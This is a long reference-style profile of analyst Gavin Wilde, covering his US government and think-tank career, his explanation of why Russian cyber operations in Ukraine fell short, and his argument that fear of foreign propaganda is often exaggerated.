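# Gavin Wilde: Career, Publications and Views on Russia, Propaganda and AI

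## What posts has Gavin Wilde held, and where does he work now?

Gavin Wilde is an American analyst who writes about Russia, cyber operations and propaganda. He worked for the US Department of Defense from 2009 to 2021, and in 2018 and 2019 he was a director on the National Security Council staff. In 2022 he joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. Carnegie now lists him as a former fellow, and the Latvian Institute of International Affairs (LIIA) in Riga lists him as a senior researcher.

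A cyber operation spies on, disrupts or damages computer systems or data. An influence operation is an organised, often covert attempt by a state or its contractors to sway opinion or politics in another country. American officials often call this "foreign malign influence". An influence operation may use disinformation, which is false or misleading material spread on purpose, but it can also use true stories and the sincere opinions of real people. Much of Wilde's writing on intelligence policy centres on this use of true stories and sincere opinions.

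Most of the dates below come from his curriculum vitae, LIIA's *Gavin Wilde*, which the institute hosts on its website.

| Years | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | BA in Russian studies, with an internship at the US embassy in Kyiv | University of Utah |
| 2009–2021 | Senior analyst | US Department of Defense |
| 2018–2019 | Director for Russia, Baltic and Caucasus affairs | National Security Council |
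| 2021 | MS in national security strategy | National War College |
| 2022 to May 2026 at the latest | Senior fellow, later nonresident fellow | Carnegie Endowment |
| From 2022 | Adjunct lecturer | Alperovitch Institute, Johns Hopkins University |
| No dates given | Senior researcher | LIIA, Riga |

### Government service

Wilde spent the last semester of his degree in Kyiv as a State Department intern and started at the Department of Defense the following year. His CV lists one title for the next twelve years, senior analyst, though his work clearly changed over that time. At some point he managed more than 80 civilians, military personnel, contractors and interns, and decided how to allocate staff, money and equipment. He also handled relations with other US agencies and with the intelligence agencies of partner countries.

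According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Gavin Wilde* profile, he held leadership, analytic and linguist roles in the US intelligence community. This is broadly consistent with his CV, since several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, belong to the Department of Defense. Neither the profile nor the CV names the agency he worked for.

Carnegie puts the length of his service at "nearly fifteen years" without giving dates, while the dated Defense Department entry in his CV covers about twelve. His time at the White House doesn't explain the difference, because it falls within those twelve years. (He may have been on loan from the department, as is common for National Security Council staff, but this isn't in the CV.) The difference might come from a job as a linguist before 2009 that he left off the CV, or from loose counting. At the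 top of the CV, Wilde calls himself a fifteen-year veteran of the "national security community", a broader phrase than Carnegie's that could include some of his work outside government.

The National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947, is where the president discusses foreign and defence policy with the vice president and senior cabinet members. The name is also commonly used for the White House staff who prepare those discussions. A director on that staff handles a region or a subject and ranks below the senior directors. Directors bring together officials from the departments that command troops and run embassies, find out where they agree and disagree, and write up options for more senior people to choose from. After a decision, directors follow up with the departments to make sure it is carried out.

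Wilde was responsible for Russia, the Baltic states and the Caucasus. The six smaller countries were Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which belong to NATO; Georgia, which wanted to join and had fought a war with Russia in 2008; Armenia, then a treaty ally of Russia; and Azerbaijan, which was aligned with neither NATO nor Russia and was in conflict with Armenia. His work on these six included security cooperation, both bilateral and through NATO, regional initiatives, and senior delegations' visits to the White House.

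He also coordinated the government's efforts against Russian influence operations, the part of the job he later wrote about. The CV lists counterintelligence, cybersecurity and election security as parts of this work. It needed a coordinator because no single department was responsible for all of it. The FBI investigated foreign agents, the Department of Homeland Security helped states protect voting systems, and the Treasury imposed sanctions. Outsiders cannot judge how much Wilde himself shaped the policy, because the CV and the profiles describe his duties rather than particular decisions, and they come from him or from organisations he worked with.

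### Intelligence agencies and social media

About a year after he left the White House, Wilde (2020) took up a problem he had encountered there. *The Intelligence Community's Role in Countering Malign Foreign Influence on Social Media* examines how intelligence agencies, which exist to watch foreigners, can monitor foreign influence operations on platforms where Americans argue about politics without also watching those Americans.

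Wilde opens with a mistake by Twitter. In November 2017 the company told Congress that it had identified a set of accounts run by a Russian troll farm, whose staff post under false identities. Researchers at Clemson University later found that several of the accounts seemed to belong to real Americans who didn't know they were under suspicion. Wilde saw this as a missed chance for Twitter and outside experts to work together, and as a warning for the intelligence agencies, which would have far more to lose from the same error.

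Wilde wrote that Russian operators were by then spending less effort on inventing stories and more on amplifying quarrels Americans were already having. An analyst who searches for such an operation by topic or hashtag will therefore also collect posts from many ordinary citizens. The rules gave limited help, since Executive Order 12333, the main authority for US intelligence collection, dates from 1981, when hardly anyone foresaw how much personal and political expression would become public. Wilde left open whether later guidelines from the attorney general and the Defense Department were good enough. He doubted that automation would solve the problem, because the training that teaches intelligence officers to respect constitutional rights is hard to write into an algorithm.

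Wilde wanted debates about surveillance, which usually weigh privacy against security, to consider legitimacy as well. He meant that the public has to understand broadly what the agencies do on social media, and accept it. An agency could stay within the law and still lose the public's trust. Once people suspect it of sorting Americans by their politics, its warnings about foreign interference also become less persuasive.

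Wilde supports this partly by citing a 1972 Supreme Court opinion, *Laird v. Tatum*, for the view that people may censor themselves merely because they know an agency is watching. The case gives him less support than it seems to. The plaintiffs were challenging the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, and the majority held that they could not sue over self-censorship of this kind without a more specific harm. The case shows that the worry is old, but not that the law protects people against it. Wilde's point about public trust can still hold without the Court's support.

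He also had practical doubts. Researchers at Imperial College London and the Catholic University of Louvain had found that removing names from large datasets does not reliably make the people in them anonymous. The RAND Corporation had warned that agencies were gathering more than they could process. Wilde thought that open social media posts are much more useful for detecting a campaign already under way than for anticipating one.

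From this he drew three principles. The agencies should concentrate on foreign actors, since nobody else has both the legal authority and the tools to find out what a foreign government intends. They should be neutral about content, studying foreign operators' techniques and tradecraft instead of choosing targets by narrative or hashtag. And they should help companies, academics and civil society by sharing what they learn about methods rather than lists of particular accounts or posts. Outside researchers would then do most of the work of analysing messages and telling the public about them. He also proposed a standing committee of senior intelligence officials to vet new tools, including artificial intelligence, for risks to civil liberties.

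The rule about content has a drawback. If a foreign operator does little more than repeat what Americans are already saying, the content may be the first thing anyone notices, and technical traces may turn up late or never. Wilde's answer is to rely on people outside government to notice it, which works only while they have funding, access to platform data and someone in government to talk to. Such government contacts have become scarcer. The National Interest (2026) reported in January that the US government had closed three offices over the previous year: the FBI's task force on foreign influence, the State Department's Global Engagement Center and a similar centre under the Director of National Intelligence. These offices were among the best placed to apply Wilde's principles, though their closure doesn't refute them.

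### Between government and Carnegie, 2021–2022

Wilde earned a master's degree with distinction from the National War College in 2021. The college, part of the National Defense University in Washington, teaches mid-career officers and civilian officials. Wilde concentrated on national cyber strategy and information warfare, and won a prize for his writing.

His Defense Department entry ends that same year and his Carnegie entry begins in 2022. No public biography names an employer for the time between. During that time, in November 2021, he argued against handing the fight against ransomware to the military in Just Security's *On Ransomware, Cyber Command Should Take a Backseat*. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. A ransomware attack earlier that year had shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel network. Cyber Command is the military body that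 defends US military networks and fights in cyberspace.

Wilde based his case partly on the Defense Department's budget for cyber operations, which was larger than those of the federal cybersecurity agency, the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division combined. He thought this imbalance was one reason ransomware had become so serious, because it left civilian defence, policing and diplomacy underfunded. He also thought investigators could break ransomware gangs as they had broken the American Mafia, by making it steadily harder for members to move about, trust one another and reach their money. In his view, sending Cyber Command after criminals might suggest to Moscow that trolls and thieves were enough to keep America's limited military hackers busy.

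Police methods have an obvious weakness because many of the gangs operate from countries that will not arrest them. In December 2021, the Institute for Security and Technology held an online panel on this problem, *Intervention or Cooperation*, where Wilde spoke. In the article he had found "the faintest glimmer of hope" in Russia's recent arrest of a credit-card fraudster. Three months later, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended the prospects for joint police work with Moscow. That part of his argument which concerned infiltrating networks and seizing payments still held, since neither depends on Russian help.

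### Carnegie and the other affiliations

The Carnegie Endowment introduced Wilde in May 2022 with a short essay he wrote, *New Scholar Spotlight* (2022). He traced his interest in the field to watching television news as a child in January 1991, when Soviet tanks advanced on the TV tower in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. He could not understand why an army would want a television tower. As an adult, he concluded that states fight over information itself, including who can send it, receive it and collect it in bulk.

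After the Cold War, he wrote, the United States treated this contest mainly as a problem of protecting networks and communications from interception or sabotage, and assumed that global connectivity would favour democracy. Years later, while helping to assess Kremlin-backed operations against US elections, he felt the country was suffering from that complacency. He wanted policymakers to stop treating cybersecurity and disinformation as separate subjects and to draw on more disciplines.

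He sounds more alarmed in the essay than in much of his later work, writing that information influenced people and societies more deeply than Washington had assumed. By 2024 he was publishing articles on the limits of foreign propaganda and the harm that fear of it can do. He was already uneasy about official overreaction in the Lawfare and ransomware pieces, so the change was more in emphasis than in his views.

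At Carnegie he belonged to the Technology and International Affairs Program. On its page for his July 2022 paper (Wilde 2022), Carnegie says the programme studies the governance and large-scale risks of new technologies, from artificial intelligence and cyber threats to biotechnology. His main studies of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine and his writing on artificial intelligence in war date from these years. His CV, whose latest publications are from May 2024, lists him as a senior fellow. Later biographies list him as a nonresident fellow, a researcher formally affiliated with a think tank but not on its full-time resident staff. He probably gave up the full-time post some time after the spring of 2024, though Carnegie has not published a date.

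Wilde has taught at the Alperovitch Institute for Cybersecurity Studies, part of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, where he developed two master's-level courses, "Information Conflict and International Order" and "Data, Tech, and Conflict". He has also given guest lectures at the Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, at the Sherman Kent School for intelligence analysts and at the West Point military academy. He also wrote about the subject of the second course in an article for the journal *American Affairs*, in which he asks whether consumer data can be both a commercial product and a strategic resource to be guarded from foreign spies.

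Wilde is a nonresident fellow at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy and a smaller role for military force. Its outlook is close to his own on cyber matters. He ended the ransomware article by insisting that military operations should rest on statecraft, not the other way round. *Cyber as statecraft, not war* (Wilde, 2022), a brief he wrote for the think tank eight months later, expresses the same idea in its title.

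Wilde has two roles at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. According to RUSI's *Gavin Wilde* page, he co-leads the North American work of its Global Partnership for Responsible Cyber Behaviour, a network of researchers who compare what different countries regard as acceptable conduct in cyberspace. He is also a member of RUSI's State Threats Taskforce, which helps Britain and its partners detect hostile activity by other states, identify who is behind it and respond.

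He is less closely connected with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS's *Gavin Wilde* page lists him as a contributing author and includes only one report, by twelve authors, on Russia's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

### His position in 2026

Gavin Wilde had left his post as a nonresident fellow at the Carnegie Endowment by 14 May 2026, when his page on its main website listed him as a "former" nonresident fellow. Carnegie Europe's page had the same wording in June. Carnegie China's page still listed him as a nonresident fellow on 1 May, but he may already have left by then, because Carnegie may not update all its regional sites on the same day. The websites therefore narrow the date of his departure to within a few months at best. In September his Carnegie Endowment profile still gave no reason for the departure, no date and no new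 employer.

Some other organisations' listings are out of date. In August 2026 Just Security's *Gavin Wilde* page still placed him at Carnegie. RUSI and CNAS use the even older title of senior fellow, as does Defense Priorities' *Gavin Wilde* page. None of these listings is evidence that he kept a Carnegie post after May.

On the available evidence, Wilde's main post appears to be senior researcher at LIIA in Riga, and his part-time roles in Washington are probably continuing. LIIA's *Gavin Wilde* staff page lists him as a senior researcher "currently based in Riga". The page also still gives his Carnegie title, so LIIA probably wrote it before he left Carnegie, and his position may have changed since. Carnegie's notice of his departure lists him as a nonresident fellow at Defense Priorities and an adjunct professor at Johns Hopkins, but in sentences carried over unchanged from his old biography.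 No announcement of a new post in 2026 has come to light.

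## Why does he think Russian cyber operations in Ukraine fell short?

Wilde thinks Russia's hackers achieved little in Ukraine because the Russian state had built its cyber forces for spying, subversion and political pressure, and then needed them to support an army. He also thinks they mostly chose the wrong targets, since attacks on civilian services made Ukrainians angry without making them give in. He developed this explanation in four publications between July 2022 and February 2024.

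Before the invasion of 24 February 2022, many Western officials and analysts expected far more from Russian cyber operations. Russian hackers had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 their NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to about 65 countries. Most early war games of an invasion began with overwhelming cyber attacks on Ukraine's internet and perhaps its power grid, according to *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023), a review of the debate by the American defence research organisation CNA.

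Microsoft counted 237 Russian cyber operations against Ukraine by late April 2022, and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported more than 1,100 cyberattacks in the first six months of the war, three times the earlier rate. Yet no hack blacked out the whole country or brought down its banks. Russian soldiers took over internet providers' buildings to shut off access, and used shells and explosives to cut the power.

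### How to judge a cyber campaign

In July 2022, Wilde urged American strategists to measure Russia's cyber results against Russia's own aims in *Assess Russia’s Cyber Performance Without Repeating Its Past Mistakes*, published in War on the Rocks.

The "past mistakes" were Russian, and the main example was how Russian military thinkers misread NATO's 1999 air war against Serbia over Kosovo. They concluded that the United States had combined computer attacks with media messages to great effect, and that such weapons would soon rival bombs. American reviewers, however, called the campaign's information operations "perhaps the greatest failure of the war", and the Pentagon's new cyber units had barely contributed. Russian theorists had therefore based their ambitions partly on American abilities that did not exist.

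Wilde feared that Americans would now do the same with Russia. A long list of hacks doesn't prove that anyone had a plan, let alone that the plan worked. But he judges Russia's operations against its theorists' hope of changing how whole societies think, a standard that almost any real campaign would fail. A single hacking unit may have had a much smaller task, such as disrupting one ministry for a day, and carried it out.

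### Three explanations from Russian military thought

The Carnegie Endowment published his fullest account, *Cyber Operations in Ukraine: Russia's Unmet Expectations*, in December 2022. Wilde reviewed three decades of Russian military thinking on the subject, using official doctrine, academic studies and journalism, and drew three hypotheses from it. Because he did not investigate the hacks themselves, his review is better evidence of what Russia had prepared its forces to do than of why a particular attack failed.

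Russian strategists rarely use the word "cyber". They write about "information confrontation" or "information war", which covers both attacks on computers and attempts to influence people. A 2011 Defence Ministry document defined information war to include damaging an opponent's systems, destabilising its society through mass psychological campaigns and forcing its government into decisions that suit the attacker. A related Soviet idea, "reflexive control", means feeding an opponent information that leads it to harm itself while believing it has chosen freely.

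Russian theorists also treat this struggle as continuous through peace and war. Wilde thinks forces built for an endless contest probably lack the reserves to do much more in wartime, when events on the ground determine what they must attack and when.

One of his hypotheses concerns the Information Operations Troops, then a new force and the nearest Russian counterpart to US Cyber Command. Officials were discussing such a force in 2012, the Defence Ministry seems to have set it up in 2014 or 2015, and the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, acknowledged it publicly only in 2017. A commercial estimate at that time put it at about 1,000 people. Its recruiters had looked mainly for recent technical graduates and young programmers.

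The troops also seem to have had a different job. Shoigu emphasised counterpropaganda, and documents leaked in 2022 list departments for disinformation, counterpropaganda, photography and video, and languages. Nobody has verified the leaks, and reports conflict about who commands the force. The point about age is still plausible, because US Cyber Command had a similar experience. It was about six years old when it attacked the Islamic State's online networks in 2016, and Ash Carter, then defence secretary, was largely disappointed with the results.

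Wilde also suggests that Russia's best hackers worked for agencies with little interest in helping an army. These were the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main domestic security agency, and the GRU, its military intelligence agency. Both specialise in spying and subversion. A spy may get to know a network well over many months, but it is hard to pass that knowledge to a military unit that wants to attack the network at a set hour. The two agencies are also old rivals. The FSB led Russia's intelligence work on Ukraine until May 2022, when President Vladimir Putin reportedly put the GRU in charge of it. The FSB may not have wanted to wreck infrastructure that Russia would need as an occupier.

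Wilde interprets even the best-known hack of the war this way. About an hour before the invasion, GRU hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which served Ukraine and other parts of Europe. He suggests that they may have wanted to push Ukrainian military communications onto channels they could tap, rather than just silence them. He infers this from the agencies' habits and presents it only as a possibility.

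His last hypothesis is about timing. Russian theorists believe that information weapons are most effective just before a war and in its opening days, after long reconnaissance. Wilde argues that the Kremlin wasted this period because it planned the invasion in great secrecy and badly misjudged Ukraine. Chatham House's *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice* (2023) reports broad agreement that the cyber forces were unprepared for the war that developed. Some analysts it cites think the hackers knew as little about the invasion plans as the ground troops did.

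Not all of Russia's cyber units can have been unaware of the coming invasion. The timing of the Viasat hack suggests that at least one GRU unit knew when the war would start, and Microsoft saw Russian reconnaissance of Ukrainian networks increase during 2021. It is more likely that some units prepared well, but for a war of a few days. Wilde also allows that, after years of Russian attacks, Ukraine's defences may simply have become good enough to stop most of the wartime attacks.

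### Information war and the survival of the regime

*No Water's Edge* (2023), which Wilde wrote with Justin Sherman, a researcher on Russian technology policy, examines why Russian doctrine pays so much attention to public opinion. It argues that the Kremlin fights over information abroad largely because it fears losing power at home. The title refers to the American saying that politics stops at the water's edge. Russia's information war has no such boundary, according to Wilde and Sherman, and is "as much a counterinsurgency as an expeditionary strategy".

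Their main evidence is official documents from Putin's time in power. In the West, information security usually means protecting networks and data. Russia's 2000 doctrine uses the term much more widely, to include the state's control over what its citizens read and hear. The 2016 version accuses foreign intelligence services of destabilising other countries with the help of religious, ethnic and human rights organisations. The 2021 national security strategy warned that the "westernization" of culture threatened Russia's "cultural sovereignty".

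Protests in Russia against election-rigging in 2011 strengthened these fears, and Putin accused Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, of giving the opposition its signal. By 2013 a businessman close to him was funding a troll farm, originally to undermine Russian opposition bloggers. It later became famous for its work on American elections. Wilde and Sherman therefore advise Western governments to watch what the Kremlin does to its critics at home, since it may later use the same methods abroad.

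This helps explain the failure in Ukraine, because leaders who regarded the Ukrainian revolutions of 2004 and 2014 as foreign plots had little reason to expect ordinary Ukrainians to resist. Doctrinal documents cannot prove that Russian leaders believe what they write, since a foreign threat is also a convenient excuse for censorship. Wilde and Sherman accept that some officials may be posturing, but they think the fear is real in Putin's inner circle. The invasion plan supports their view because it counted on the Ukrainian government collapsing, and a leader who only pretended to think that Ukrainians were foreign puppets would have been unlikely to expect that.

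### Attacks on civilian targets

Wilde's last major paper on the subject, *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* (2024), examines the targets of Russia's cyber attacks. He borrows two terms from American nuclear strategy of the 1960s. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's troops, weapons and command posts to reduce its ability to fight, while countervalue attacks target the things a society depends on, such as electricity, banks, supply chains and telephones, to reduce its will to fight. Wilde counts the Viasat hack as an attempt at counterforce, but argues that most of Russia's other cyber attacks on Ukraine over the previous decade were countervalue, partly because Russian theory favoured them and partly because civilian targets are easier to reach.

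Wilde cites the late 2023 attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. GRU hackers had been inside its network for a long time. Hidden access to a phone company is valuable to an intelligence agency in wartime, but the hackers put it at risk by knocking the service offline. Kyivstar restored the service within days. Wilde does not deny that the attack disrupted people's lives, but he finds that Russia gained little from it beyond meeting the GRU's need to be seen "doing something" for the war.

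He goes further and says the whole approach backfired. His main evidence is the history of bombing. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that coercion "hardly ever succeeds by raising costs and risks to civilians". Bombing usually made people angrier and more united. Wilde also cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel, which found that cyber attacks on civilian services caused more anger than anxiety and did not reduce people's trust in the state to protect them. Ukraine became a model of digital government during a decade of attacks, and Western governments and companies gave it an extraordinary amount of help with cyber defence.

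The evidence that the attacks failed is stronger than the evidence that they backfired. Western help on that scale came after an invasion with tanks and missiles, and nobody can say how much Ukraine would have received in response to the hacking alone. Any effect of the hacking on Ukrainian morale is also hard to separate from the effect of the invasion. The surveys come from countries that were not facing such an invasion, so they are only a rough guide to Ukraine.

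### How the argument compares with other studies

The closest check on Wilde's work is *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* by his Carnegie colleague Bateman (2022), which looked at what the hacks did instead of what Russian theorists had hoped for. Bateman concluded that disruptive attacks may have helped the invasion modestly at the start, then fell sharply in number and impact within weeks. He thought physical weapons had done several orders of magnitude more damage to almost every kind of target. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study of attack data by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that attacks had become more frequent but not more severe.

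Two NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, disagreed, and in April 2022 called cyber operations Russia's biggest military success of the war so far. Much of the dispute was about the Viasat hack. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described a "really huge loss in communications", but later agreed that there was no information that the hack had worsened communications within the military. CNA's explanation for the wider dispute is that companies and officials who defend networks tend to report how much activity they see, while outside analysts ask whether it changed the war, so both groups can be right.

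Bateman and Wilde agree that Russian cyber operations fell short but differ on why. Bateman gives more weight to capacity, because he thinks Russia could keep up the necessary pace of attacks for only a few weeks. He also stresses the strength of Ukraine's defenders and their foreign partners. He writes that cyber operations might not have been much more useful even if several of these factors had been different. This is a serious challenge to Wilde, because if hacking is of limited use in any large war of artillery and territory, Russia's doctrine and the rivalry between its agencies explain less than he suggests. To settle the question, analysts would need to see a country with better-organised cyber forces fight a war on a similar scale.

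In *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, Sherman (2025) argues that most of the proposed causes operated together. He warns that a poor wartime performance does not prove that Russia's hackers lack skill. He cites Wilde's countervalue argument with approval, though as Wilde's co-author he is not a fully independent judge. Sherman notes that two scholars, Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk, predicted two weeks before the invasion that cyber operations would be of secondary importance. Because they made this prediction before seeing how Russia's agencies performed, it fits Bateman's doubts better than Wilde's hypotheses.

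Events in 2026 partly support Wilde. Microsoft ranked Ukraine third in the world for cyber attacks, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel* (2026), but the ranking measures activity, not effect. Russia caused widespread internet failures in Kyiv that September by attacking two data centres with drones, according to *Kyberválka na Ukrajině, září 2026* (2026), a monthly digest from the Czech aid group Team 4 Ukraine. In early November, hackers attacked civilian alert apps in both Ukraine and Russia, and people received fake emergency warnings, though it was unclear whether the two attacks were related, according to PBS News' *Ukraine and Russia both report fake emergency alerts after cyberattacks target apps* (2026).

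Other reports from 2026 fit his account less well. Ivanyshyn (2026) reports in *Russia uses AI in cyberattacks against Ukraine, Europe, targeting WhatsApp accounts* that the AI company Anthropic found Russian hackers using AI against Ukrainian and other European targets, often military drone suppliers. Spying on arms suppliers is closer to counterforce, a shift Wilde had said was possible. Russia may also benefit from its operations off the battlefield. Western agencies believe Russian hackers tested methods on Ukraine before using them against NATO countries, American nuclear researchers and defence firms, according to Osmanqizi (2026) in *Russian Hackers Target US Nuclear Scientists After Testing Cyberattacks on Ukraine*. AI may be changing the balance too. Ilves and Rogers (2026), in *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks*, describe a growing number of Russian AI-powered hacks but also regard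 Ukraine's defences as a model for the West.

### What public evidence cannot show

Bateman thinks Russia's wartime hackers were mainly collecting intelligence. Their success is hard to judge, because a theft of military plans may stay secret for decades, while everyone notices a hack that shuts down a phone network. He looked for indirect signs of success and found few. Russian gunners, for example, seemed to find their targets with drones rather than hacked data. He had to assume, however, that undetected operations were not vastly more effective than the known ones.

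The public record is also uneven. Ukraine's government has reasons to sound optimistic, security companies have reasons to advertise their successes, and hacked companies may play down the damage. Attacks on civilian services are harder to hide than attacks on army networks, so counts of known incidents may exaggerate how much Russia concentrated on civilians. The Carnegie Endowment's *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* points out that outsiders also don't know what the two sides were trying to achieve. Wilde admits most of this, and writes that probably only Ukrainian and Russian commanders know the true extent of the cyber war.

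### American policy

Wilde draws a similar lesson for the United States, which he thinks should accept that it cannot deter most foreign hacking and put more effort into helping society recover from it. He would leave much of this work to civilian agencies, companies and the police. He took that position in his 2021 article on ransomware. In 2024 he also wrote about how law-enforcement agencies sometimes break into criminals' networks to disable them.

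## How much power does he think foreign propaganda has?

Wilde thinks foreign propaganda has much less power over Americans than politicians of both parties tend to assume. He coordinated White House work against secret foreign campaigns to sway the American public, and he has no doubt that Russia and China run them. But he doubts that these campaigns can reliably change what people believe or how they vote, and he thinks exaggerated fear of them is also harmful.

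He made this case in two articles published months before the 2024 US presidential election. The Texas National Security Review published the longer one, *From Panic to Policy* (2024), in March, and Foreign Affairs published the other, which he wrote with three colleagues, in May. In the first, he defines propaganda as deliberate and systematic attempts to use media to shape perceptions and direct behaviour.

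### The direct-effects model

Wilde mainly criticizes the direct-effects model, the idea that a message changes what its audience thinks or does in a uniform, predictable way. Scholars later caricatured it as the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" model. Wilde traces it to Americans who had helped rally support for the First World War. One of them, the journalist Walter Lippmann, came to think it unrealistic to expect ordinary citizens to master the issues they voted on. Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, went further and wanted leaders to engineer the public's consent. The communications theorist Harold Lasswell wanted American officials to manipulate their own public to shield democracy from dictatorship.

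Lippmann thought people gained knowledge individually, through isolated contact with objects, but the philosopher John Dewey thought they gained it through their dealings with one another. In Dewey's view, people never interpret a message alone, because friends and neighbours help to decide what it means. Later researchers moved towards this view. The sociologist Joseph Klapper argued that media mostly reinforce views people already hold, and scholars gradually stopped looking for uniform effects and turned to subtler ones such as agenda-setting, the power of news coverage to influence which issues people think about.

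Wilde fears that officials in Washington have returned to Lippmann's early belief in the power of propaganda. The history supports his doubt that propaganda affects everyone the same way, but setting the agenda is also a form of power. A foreign campaign that cannot determine what Americans think might still influence what they argue about for a week.

### Why research and data have not settled the matter

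Wilde says researchers have reached no consensus on how well foreign propaganda works. He argues that if scholars cannot work out how media change people, Russian and Chinese intelligence officers probably can't either. He also cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who thinks people ignore most attempts to persuade them, and the philosopher Dan Williams, who describes a market in which people look for justifications for what they already want to believe.

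The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks. People brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was, and a propagandist may likewise need only to try many messages and repeat the ones that spread. Wilde also reports contrary evidence from the political scientist Dov Levin, who studied past interventions by great powers in foreign elections. These powers spread scandal and disinformation about candidates, and also used threats, promises and campaign money. Levin found that such meddling may have had a statistically significant effect on results. Wilde replies that success seems to depend on conditions in the target country, such as existing doubts about its institutions and leaders. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that propaganda is weak.

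Many politicians fear that huge collections of personal data have changed all this. They worried first about Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that harvested data from millions of Facebook users for political campaigns, and later about the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Wilde gives several reasons for doubt:

- Somebody has to choose what counts as data. Platforms record clicks and shares, but much of what forms a person's views happens elsewhere.
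- Large databases are full of coincidental patterns, so an analyst who searches for long enough will find some that mean nothing.
- Researchers have no society free of lies and propaganda to use as a baseline.
- Advertisers hold vast amounts of personal data and have every reason to use it well, yet the science of how online advertising affects buying is still unsettled.

In Hendrix's podcast *Don't Hype Disinfo, Say Disinfo Experts* (May 2024), Wilde called the attraction of social media data a "streetlight effect", after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He said that religion, income and conversations with the barber also help form beliefs, but are much harder to feed into an algorithm.

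### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

The most detailed evidence he cites about Russia comes from a survey that followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) reported it in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency was the Russian troll farm that ran the campaign. The polling firm YouGov questioned the users in three waves between April and the end of October, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected eight months of posts, about 1.2 billion, from the accounts the users followed and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

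One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to Russian posts, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already leaned towards Donald Trump. In the last month, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

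Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their minds more. They looked at people's positions on eight policy issues (including Trump's border wall), how far apart people thought the candidates were, and how people voted. They found no meaningful relationship. Their best estimate was that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 90 per cent range ran from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that range is just above Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but Hillary Clinton would have needed to win other states as well. These results make a decisive effect unlikely but don't quite exclude one.

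The study has other limits, most of which its authors point out. They could see which posts were in a feed but not which ones anybody read. They did not assign the posts at random, so they do not claim to have measured cause and effect. Few Democrats had much Russian material in their feeds, so the results are a poor guide to how it might have affected them. The data also cover only Twitter, leaving out both Facebook, which estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian content over two years, and the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails.

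In a footnote, Wilde acknowledges one contrary study, Ruck and colleagues' *Internet Research Agency Twitter Activity Predicted 2016 U.S. Election Polls* (2019). The link between the agency's tweets and the polls might mean that its trolls moved opinion, or that trolls and voters were reacting to the same news. A survey that follows the same people over time would better show whether individuals changed their minds. Wilde writes only that newer studies contradict the older finding, without explaining why readers should prefer them.

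### How counter-measures can backfire

Wilde writes that Americans in the Cold War knew what nuclear weapons could do but were unsure what Soviet leaders intended, whereas online propaganda is obviously hostile but its effect is uncertain. He thinks uncertainty about the effect makes governments overreact. By 2020 the United States was using its armed forces, police, diplomats, spies and sanctions against foreign attempts to weaken confidence in elections, while researchers still disagreed about whether the 2016 operation had changed any votes.

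Wilde argues that official warnings about foreign propaganda can give Russian operators publicity in America and credit with their bosses in Moscow. He expects a government that polices falsehood online to look partisan, because every administration has a political agenda. It may also start to copy its opponents. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, reportedly created a small network of fake social media profiles to spread its own messages. Wilde also cites research suggesting that alarm about manipulation may itself reduce faith in democracy and make people readier to accept limits on speech. That research bears more directly on his claim than most of his other examples, which show that a policy was controversial but don't measure a loss of trust.

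Wilde's alternative is for leaders to work first on the domestic problems that affect trust in institutions. An OECD survey in 22 democracies found that this trust depends on whether people have fair access to policymaking, whether officials respond to their concerns, and how corrupt they think the government is. Wilde admits that these problems are not simple to solve. He also suggests that more "deliberate ignoring" of online propaganda may be in order. The survey is good evidence about where trust comes from, but it did not test whether better government makes foreign propaganda fail.

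### Denial and exaggeration

Wilde wrote *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat* (2024) for Foreign Affairs with Olga Belogolova, Lee Foster and Thomas Rid. Belogolova had overseen policy on influence operations at Meta, Foster had led the analysis of them at the security company Mandiant, and Rid had written a history of disinformation. The four argue that both denying and exaggerating the threat help the propagandist. Denial leaves people unprepared, while exaggeration may lead them to conclude that foreigners control their politicians and that their fellow citizens cannot think for themselves.

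The authors found exaggeration in both parties. Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, said Russian propaganda had "infected a good chunk of my party's base". Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker, called demands for a ceasefire in Gaza "Mr. Putin's message". In the authors' view, politicians who make such remarks blame foreigners for disputes that began at home.

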